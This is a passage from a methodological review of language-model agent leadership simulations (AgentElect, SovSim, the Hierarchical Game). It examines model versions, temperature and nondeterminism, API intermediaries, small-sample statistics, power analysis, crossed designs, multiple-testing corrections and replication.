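| Reasoning | Two models labelled as thinking, no limit given | Models labelled by type, mode given only for Grok-4.1 | Not given |
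| Temperature | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Longest output | At least 16,000 tokens | Not given | 800 tokens |
| Prompts | Published | Published | Published in shortened form |

Seyedin and colleagues write that their results reflect "specific model snapshots", but don't say which ones. Faulkner and colleagues have released their code, as has Borah, and the code may contain more exact model names. If it uses an alias, though, it won't identify the exact snapshot.

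The output limit could matter for Gemini 2.5 Flash because it can generate hidden reasoning before answering. It had at least 16,000 tokens in AgentElect but 800 in the Hierarchical Game, where they had to cover its written reasoning, a public message, a private message, a contribution and, at elections, a vote and a speech. If hidden reasoning was on in the Hierarchical Game and counted towards the limit, some answers may have been cut short. If it was off, the two studies tested Gemini in different modes under the same name.

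### Did GPT-4o think before it voted?

Faulkner and colleagues correctly state that Gemini 2.5 Flash uses thinking tokens and GPT-4.1 does not, but they are wrong that GPT-4o uses them. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, four months before o1, its first model with hidden reasoning, and Borah lists GPT-4o as a non-reasoning model. The sources Faulkner and colleagues cite don't support their claim. One is OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, an earlier model, and the other is a paper by different researchers about training models to write out their thoughts.

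GPT-4o produced some reasoning in AgentElect, because the honesty prompt includes an instruction to give a step-by-step rationale. SovSim's prompts also call for an explanation before the answer, and the Hierarchical Game's output format has a "thinking" field. A "non-reasoning" model in these studies therefore still writes reasons, but it hasn't been trained to work through a problem at length in hidden text before answering.

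The labeling error doesn't affect any catch, vote or survival figure in AgentElect, but it does affect how the models should be grouped. With the label corrected, Gemini is the only reasoning model of the three, and the only one whose leaderless groups usually kept the fish stock from collapsing. Leaders may therefore do more to prevent collapse when agents plan badly on their own. One reasoning model isn't enough to establish this, since Gemini differs from the other two in many ways, but a study could test it by running Gemini with thinking on and off.

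### GPT-5, o3 and a temperature of 0

Borah lists GPT-5 as a non-reasoning model and reports a temperature of 0 for all eleven models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which Borah cites, describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's API, "gpt-5" is the reasoning model, which does not accept a temperature of 0. The chat version, which has a separate name, answers without hidden reasoning and does accept a temperature of 0. Borah's label and temperature for GPT-5 are therefore both correct if he used the chat version, but probably both wrong if he used "gpt-5".

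Whether GPT-5 was the reasoning version or the chat version affects how to read the collapses in which peasants grabbed money before the king could take it. Borah found this to be the main pattern of failure in only three models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. If GPT-5 was the reasoning version, all three were reasoning models, and the pattern may come from that kind of training. If it was the chat version, the pattern also occurs without hidden reasoning. Borah cites work by Piedrahita and colleagues in which reasoning models contributed less to a common good than other models, which makes it plausible that the pattern comes from reasoning training.

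The o3 and o4-mini models can't have run at temperature 0 as described, because OpenAI fixes their temperature at the default of 1 and rejects requests for any other value. The description could be accurate only if "temperature 0" means that the software tried to set it. Most likely the software left the setting out for these two models, or a program between it and OpenAI removed it.

The claim that every model ran under the same, supposedly deterministic, settings is false. A comparison of o3 with GPT-4o therefore changes the temperature as well as the model, although temperature alone probably doesn't explain much of the difference, since raising it had little effect on GPT-4o's groups. The comparison between o3's bosses and o3's kings is still valid, provided both ran at the same default temperature.

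### Why the same prompt can get different answers at temperature 0

A language model gives each possible next token a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose a king is about to write the amount he takes, and the only candidates are "12", with a score of 2.0, and "15", with a score of 1.9. At a temperature of 0.7 he writes "12" about 54 per cent of the time. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of "12" approaches 100 per cent, and at 0 the software simply picks the highest score.

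The scores can vary slightly, though. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A provider's server processes requests from many customers together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order of addition. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. This matters only when two tokens are almost tied, because it can then change which one the model outputs, and everything the model writes afterwards may change too. In an agent society, the other agents then respond to the changed text.

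Piatti and colleagues warned about this in GovSim, and SovSim shows how large the effect can be. Its game has no chance events, because the pool always doubles and agents move in the same order. GPT-4o ran at temperature 0 with the same prompts each time. Yet in the game with a lying king, its pool lasted twelve months in three runs and failed in the other two. The published mean (8.0 months) and standard deviation (5.48) imply that those two runs ended after two months each.

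This also undermines one of SovSim's statistical methods. Borah pairs runs by seed because a boss run and a king run with the same seed supposedly share the same random events. If the game has no random events, the seed fixes nothing in it, and the first boss run is no more like the first king run than like the fourth. The count of pairs in which the boss's group lasted longer then depends on an arbitrary pairing, though the average survival times are unaffected.

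With Llama-3.3-70B, Grok-4.1, Gemma-3-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash, every published measure of the king game was the same in all five runs, to the precision given. Each model's runs look like one simulation repeated five times. The restraint of Gemini-3.1-Flash's king, SovSim's best candidate for a benevolent ruler, may therefore come from a single sequence of decisions. To find out whether that restraint was typical of the model, a researcher would have to raise the temperature, reword the prompt or start with a different pool.

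### What an intermediary adds

Seyedin and colleagues reached all six models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to the companies that run the models. This lets one program use every model, but it can also change the experiment. When several companies host the same model, OpenRouter may send consecutive requests to different companies, depending on price or availability. These companies may differ in numerical precision, in how they format the prompt or in which settings they accept. If a company doesn't support a setting, the request may go through without it. Two agents in the same election could therefore run on slightly different versions of the same model.

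The risk is greatest for models with public weights, such as DeepSeek V3. The name "DeepSeek V3" is also ambiguous, because DeepSeek released an updated V3 in March 2025. "Qwen Plus" is ambiguous too, because Alibaba uses the name for a series of models that it updates over time. Researchers can ask OpenRouter to use only one host and can record which host answered each request, but Seyedin and colleagues don't mention doing either.

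Two of their experiments include what should be the same condition, with five copies of one model, no manager and no messages. The table gives the share of decisions in which an agent contributed anything.

| Model | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 97% |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 4.5% |
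| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0% |

Seyedin and colleagues used the first column to classify Gemini as a reliable cooperator and DeepSeek as a conditional one. The second column would reverse those labels. The difference could be due to a change of host or version between the experiments, or to chance, since the temperature was 0.7 and there were few runs. (Five runs contain 500 decisions, and 55.5 per cent of 500 is not a whole number, so the second experiment must have had fewer.) A record of hosts and versions would help distinguish these explanations.

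### Were these the strongest models available?

Seyedin and colleagues did not use the strongest generally available model from each family, although they say they did. They accessed their models in June 2026 and published the study that August. Other leadership experiments had already used newer models than those in the Hierarchical Game. SovSim included GPT-5, Grok-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-3.1-Flash, and Emergence World had run Claude Sonnet 4.6 that spring. The Hierarchical Game used GPT-4o, which was two years old, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Google also sold the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Faulkner and colleagues used to classify their leaders' messages.

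Older models are a reasonable choice for an experiment because they cost less and make it easier to compare results with earlier work. The results are evidence about those six models, but they can't support a general claim that frontier models keep their managers in office or trade favours for votes.

Groups with a king survived with GPT-4o and collapsed with GPT-5, so newer models don't necessarily lead better. In AgentElect's eight-agent groups with the honesty prompt, electing a leader made less difference with GPT-4.1 than with GPT-4o, mainly because groups without a leader did better with GPT-4.1.

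### When the model is no longer for sale

Companies eventually withdraw old models. The Port of Mars experiment with selfish and altruistic leaders, which appeared in June 2025, used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model Google no longer offered by the end of that year. Readers can still check the published prompts and figures, but nobody outside Google can rerun the experiment on the same model.

This makes a failed replication hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher reruns the Hierarchical Game in 2027 on the models then available, and the voters regularly replace their managers. The first result may have been a fluke of a few runs, or the newer models may vote differently. Running the old snapshot alongside the new one would distinguish these explanations, but only while the old one is still available. The best time to repeat a leadership study is therefore soon after publication, before the company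 withdraws the model.

Researchers can keep copies of models with public weights, so SovSim's games with Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B should remain repeatable for years, provided someone records the exact files, numerical precision and software. Under a king, the groups of agents running on each model collapsed within two simulated months, so a rerun would be quick and cheap. It could also include the neutral labels that Borah tried on only two OpenAI models.

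Faulkner and colleagues strongly advise repeating their study on any new model before using it in practice. They compare three models, and Borah compares eleven, but Faulkner and colleagues, Borah, and Seyedin and colleagues don't report running the same test on two snapshots of one model. The comparisons of GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 come closest, but those are separate products, which may differ in size, training and reasoning. These comparisons show that a finding can change between products from the same company, but not how much it changes when a company updates a model without renaming it.

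There is even less evidence about the newest models. Chen's experiment on group favouritism included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but it had no leaders. AgentElect, SovSim and the Hierarchical Game predate both models.

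## How many runs and which comparisons a leadership claim needs

Borah ran each SovSim game five times per model, and Seyedin and colleagues ran some conditions of the Hierarchical Game only twice. A handful of runs can show that a king's rule may end in collapse, but not how often it does. If the comparison group differs in more than its leader, extra runs will measure the combined effect of all the differences more precisely, but they won't isolate the leader's effect.

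### What five runs can rule out

When a study counts the runs in which a shared resource survives, the exact 95 per cent binomial interval gives the true survival rates reasonably compatible with that count. If the true rate were at the lower end of the interval, a count at least as high as the one observed would have a 2.5 per cent chance of occurring. If it were at the upper end, a count at least as low would have the same chance. When the resource survives in all $n$ runs, the lower end is $0.025^{1/n}$, which is 0.48 for five runs.

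| Runs that survived | Exact 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0–52% |
| 2 of 5 | 5–85% |
| 3 of 5 | 15–95% |
| 5 of 5 | 48–100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69–100% |
| 30 of 30 | 88–100% |

Five survivals out of five are therefore compatible with a society that collapses about half the time. In SovSim's king game, GPT-4o's pool survived in all five runs and o3's in two of five, and the intervals for their survival rates overlap widely. In an exact test, which shuffles the ten results between the two models, a gap at least this large appears in 17 per cent of shuffles, so the difference could easily be chance.

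A complete reversal is more convincing. GPT-5's pool survived all five runs with a boss and none of the five with a king. Only 2 of the 252 ways to divide the ten runs equally between the two conditions produce a gap that large, so the p-value is 0.008, the smallest an exact test can give with five runs per condition. Yet Borah reports a p-value below one in a million for GPT-4o-mini, whose groups lasted twelve months as equals and one month under a king in every run. Because the runs within each condition didn't vary, the paired t-test divides by a standard deviation of zero. Borah recognises this problem for GPT-4o but not for GPT-4o-mini.

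These intervals also assume that runs are independent. If Gemini-3.1-Flash's five matching king runs are really one simulation, its interval is 2.5 to 100 per cent.

### Why 27 elections may count as ten

Elections within one group are not independent either, because the same agents vote each time, with the same habits and history. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) uses the term pseudoreplication for treating such observations as independent. It recommends reducing each independent run to one number and calculating the statistics from those numbers.

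Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

$$D = 1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of elections per group and $\rho$ describes how alike elections in the same group are. At $\rho=0$ they are no more alike than elections in different groups, and at $\rho=1$ they always have the same result. Dividing the number of elections by $D$ gives the effective sample size.

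Seyedin and colleagues report that the incumbent won all 27 elections in same-model groups. If these elections came from nine groups with three elections each, and $\rho$ was 0.8, then $D=2.6$ and the 27 elections provide about as much information as ten independent ones. The lower limit for the true re-election rate then drops from 87 per cent to about 70 per cent. Neither assumption comes from the paper, and $\rho$ cannot be estimated from identical results.

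Even 70 per cent is far above the 20 per cent expected if five candidates were equally popular, so the incumbents' advantage is real. But a manager with a 70 per cent chance at each election would win three in a row only about a third of the time, which does not support the abstract's claim that the first manager "stays in power indefinitely".

The evidence for a contrast with mixed groups is weaker still. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that leadership changes only in groups that mix model families, because all four changes in their study happened in such groups. Mixed groups held 48 of the 75 elections, so if the four changes had fallen at random among all 75, they would all have landed in mixed groups 16 per cent of the time. This calculation treats the elections as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

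### The same condition, run twice

The Hierarchical Game in effect includes a rerun, because two of its experiments used silent, unmanaged groups. Gemini's cooperation was 96 per cent in the first and 55.5 per cent in the second, while Grok's was 16 and then 4.5 per cent. This counts as a failed repeat only if the set-ups were the same, and the appendix lists no difference in the rules or prompts.

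The two experiments probably used different numbers of runs. GPT-4o's 99.7 per cent in the first is consistent with 299 of 300 decisions, or three runs of 100 decisions each. Every cooperation rate in the second is a multiple of 0.5 per cent, as two runs of that size would produce.

If we treat each decision as independent, Gemini's 40.5-point gap is about eleven standard errors wide, which seems to rule out chance. But if we count each run as one result, we are comparing only three results with two. Even if all three runs in the first experiment had more cooperation than both runs in the second, a random shuffle would produce that pattern one time in ten. The second experiment's average of 55.5 per cent could also come from Gemini cooperating in every decision of one run and 11 per cent of decisions in the other. The repeat did not reproduce the original figure, but we can't tell from the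 published averages whether anything other than chance was responsible.

Seyedin and colleagues say that private messages can be worse than silence, because Gemini's cooperation fell from 55.5 to 31.5 per cent when agents could communicate only in private. They acknowledge that they give no estimates of variance, and they advise caution about differences of "a few percentage points". But this 24-point drop is smaller than the gap between the two silent conditions, so differences of 20 or 30 points need caution too.

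Some conditions were much steadier. When Seyedin and colleagues raised the cost of being manager from three tokens a round to five, average contributions changed by no more than one token in the five models listed in their table. The table omits Qwen, which had the lowest cooperation when agents did not communicate. Agents in these groups could exchange messages, which may have helped them settle on a stable pattern.

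One of the study's main claims, that Grok's cooperation rose from 16 to 100 per cent once a manager could punish it, rests on comparing managed groups that could communicate with baseline groups that could not. A larger sample would not fix this. Grok groups with full communication and no manager cooperated 95 per cent of the time, so the manager added at most five points. For Qwen, the proper baseline is 62 per cent instead of zero, and its managed groups reached 56 to 76 per cent. Most of the apparent effect of authority in these two models could therefore come from letting the agents talk.

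### How many groups to run

Suppose a researcher expects incumbents to win re-election in 90 per cent of groups under the ordinary rules and 60 per cent when the software shuffles the candidates. The researcher records one result per group and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference (80 per cent power) at a 5 per cent significance threshold. The number of groups needed in each condition is approximately

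$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1=0.9$, $p_2=0.6$ and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.75. The top of the fraction is about 2.83 and the bottom is 0.09, so $n$ comes to 31.5, or 32 groups per condition. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, also uses a normal approximation for this kind of calculation. A stricter exact test would need about 38 groups. With five per condition, it would detect the difference only about one time in 18.

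Holding more elections in each group only slightly reduces the number of groups needed. With the same assumed $\rho$ of 0.8, three elections in a group provide as much information as 1.15 independent elections, which lowers the requirement from 32 groups to 28.

Smaller differences take many more groups to detect, with about 200 per condition needed to tell 90 per cent from 80. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives much lower numbers for testing individual agents: nine runs to detect a two-point improvement and 36 for a one-point improvement. Fewer runs are enough there because the scores vary by only a point or two between runs, whereas a group's election gives a single yes or no. In both cases, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

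*When is Enough Enough?* (2026) argues that power analysis is usually inappropriate for simulations, because researchers can add runs until even a trivial difference is statistically significant. With about 39,000 groups per condition, a researcher could reliably detect a rise in re-election from 50 to 51 per cent, which would hardly count as entrenchment. The objection has less force when every run requires paid calls to a language model, but it is still a good reason to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. The researcher should then report the effect size with an uncertainty interval, alongside any p-value.

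### A crossed design for one claim

Take the claim that holding office makes an agent more likely to win the next election. A crossed design tests every combination of the features that might produce this result by accident:

- four models;
- two wordings of the same neutral persona;
- two memory formats, a full log of votes or a summary naming past winners;
- two candidate orders, with the incumbent first or in a random position.

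This makes 32 combinations. Running two groups in each gives 64 groups, with 32 on either side of each two-way comparison, as the calculation above requires. Testing the three two-way features one at a time would take 128 groups, with 32 in the standard condition and 32 in each of three variants. Each of the four models has only 16 groups, so this design can detect only very large differences between models.

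Each group plays five rounds without a leader and then votes. The researcher saves the game at that point and continues it in three versions: the winner takes office, the software appoints an agent at random, or nobody takes office. In all three, the agents vote again five rounds later. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) uses a similar method with small teams of language models. It generates the opening vote once and reuses it as the baseline for every condition, which prevents differences in the opening from being mistaken for effects of leadership.

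If randomly appointed leaders win the next vote far more often than the same agents do when nobody holds office, office itself gives them an advantage. If the same agent keeps winning when nobody holds office, its popularity or its label is enough to explain the result. Comparing groups with and without leaders also shows whether a leader raises everyone's earnings, in which case voters may be rewarding performance. A claim of entrenchment still needs a comparison between leaders and challengers with equally good records.

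The next step is to split the variance, meaning to measure how much of the difference between groups goes with each feature. Because the design is balanced, a two-way feature's share is

$$\frac{d^2}{4\bar p(1-\bar p)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between its two re-election rates and $\bar p$ is the overall rate. The table shows invented results for the 64 groups with elected leaders, of whom 48 won again.

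| Feature | Leaders re-elected | Share of variance | Expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log / summary | 19 / 29 of 32 | 13% | 1.6% |
| Random position / incumbent first | 22 / 26 of 32 | 2% | 1.6% |
| First / second persona wording | 24 / 24 of 32 | 0% | 1.6% |
| Four models | 8, 12, 12 and 16 of 16 | 17% | 4.8% |
| Combinations of features, and chance | | 68% | 90% |

Here the memory format matters, while speaking order explains about as much variation as chance would. A large unexplained remainder is normal for yes-or-no results. The two groups in each combination have identical settings, so any difference between them must be chance, which helps separate chance from the rest of the remainder. The rest comes from interactions between factors, such as a summary that protects incumbents in one model and has no effect in another. Ye and colleagues found differences of this kind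 with persona formats, so an average across models could hide the most important result. If speaking order had mattered most, the claim could have counted as sensitive to its implementation under the TRAILS audit card.

### The cost of testing everything

A 5 per cent significance threshold produces an average of one false positive in every 20 tests of effects that don't exist. A study that tests 20 unrelated metrics, none with a real effect, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false positive, since $1-0.95^{20}=0.64$. The Hierarchical Game has 136 conditions and compares 130 of them with earlier experiments. If none of the changes had any effect, testing one metric in each comparison would still produce six or seven false positives on average. Seyedin and colleagues don't run significance tests, but picking the most striking differences carries the same risk.

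Holm's correction reduces this risk. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, letting agents write laws when fish were plentiful raised the share of runs in which everyone avoided starvation from 52.5 to 75 per cent. The p-value was 0.035 before correction and 0.211 after correction for six tests. The paper reports both p-values, but its abstract still says that self-rule helps.

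On the same paper's harshest lake, extended reasoning (p = 0.006) raised the success rate as much as the stocked treasury did (p = 0.002). Both effects would be significant after a Holm correction for the three changes tested there, but the dictator's effect (p = 0.062) would not.

Researchers with dozens of exploratory metrics can use the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected proportion of false positives among the results they report as significant. For a claim about entrenchment, it is simpler to choose one main outcome before the first run and label everything else exploratory.

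### What a small study can establish

Small laboratories can't always afford 30 runs per condition. But the crossed design above would need only about 6,400 agent turns, because each opening serves three versions and the game stops after the second vote. The Hierarchical Game used at least 27,200 turns, assuming only two runs per condition. That budget could have paid for a thorough test of one claim, but Seyedin and colleagues spread it across a dozen topics. For comparison, *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reports 30 independent runs of a simulated technology forum, each covering 30 days.

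A few runs are enough to show that a behaviour is possible or that a rule completely reverses the outcome. *The Energy Society* (2026), a study of agents competing to survive, uses five seeds per setting and describes its results as "evidence of possible dynamics", a fair description of most work of this size. Showing that a leader rarely misbehaves takes many more runs. Ruling out a misconduct rate of 10 per cent takes about 35 runs in a row without misconduct.

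Many models with a few runs each can also support a general claim. In SovSim, groups with a king had fewer surviving runs than groups of equals in nine models, the same number in two and more in none. If a king were as likely to help as to harm, all nine differences would go in the same direction only 0.4 per cent of the time. Five of the eleven models come from OpenAI and may behave similarly, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it would be from eleven unrelated models. Still, the evidence that kings generally endanger the pool is much stronger than the evidence five runs provide for any claim about one model.

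Another way to reduce computation is to freeze a single decision and rerun only that step. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* collected 5,760 expulsion ballots by crossing eight models, two reasoning modes, three levels of scarcity, two possible victims, 12 versions of the text and five repeats. No ballot affected another, and each needed one response instead of a twelve-month simulation. A researcher could test incumbency in the same way by saving one election and changing only which candidate the prompt describes as the current leader. However, all 5,760 ballots concerned the same law, so they provide little evidence about how agents would vote on other laws. Frozen ballots also can't show how a biased vote affects the rest of the game.

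### Has anyone repeated a leadership study?

As of early October 2026, no outside team seems to have published a rerun of AgentElect, SovSim or the Hierarchical Game. Borah's reruns with neutral labels and other temperatures were part of the original study. The Port of Mars experiment adapted a game first played by people, so it doesn't repeat an earlier study of artificial leaders.

The closest outside replication is *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, which repeated GovSim's fishing game without leaders. A University of Amsterdam team had about 70 hours of computing time and ran each setting three times. Every original model they retested had the same outcome as before, whether survival or collapse. GPT-4o's average catch was 71.3 tons per fisher, compared with 71.4 in the original. If the model and conditions were equivalent, its three surviving runs can be added to the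 original five, and eight survivals in eight runs raise the lower confidence limit for its survival rate from 48 to 63 per cent.

The researchers also tried a mathematically equivalent story in which housemates remove rubbish from a shared home. Groups of GPT-4o-mini agents had emptied the lake within a month in every run, but they lasted all twelve months in the rubbish story. A replication of a leadership study should therefore repeat the original story exactly and then try another. The Amsterdam team found that GovSim's published set-up files did not work, and the original researchers fixed them after the team contacted them. An outside team could start from the public code for AgentElect or SovSim.
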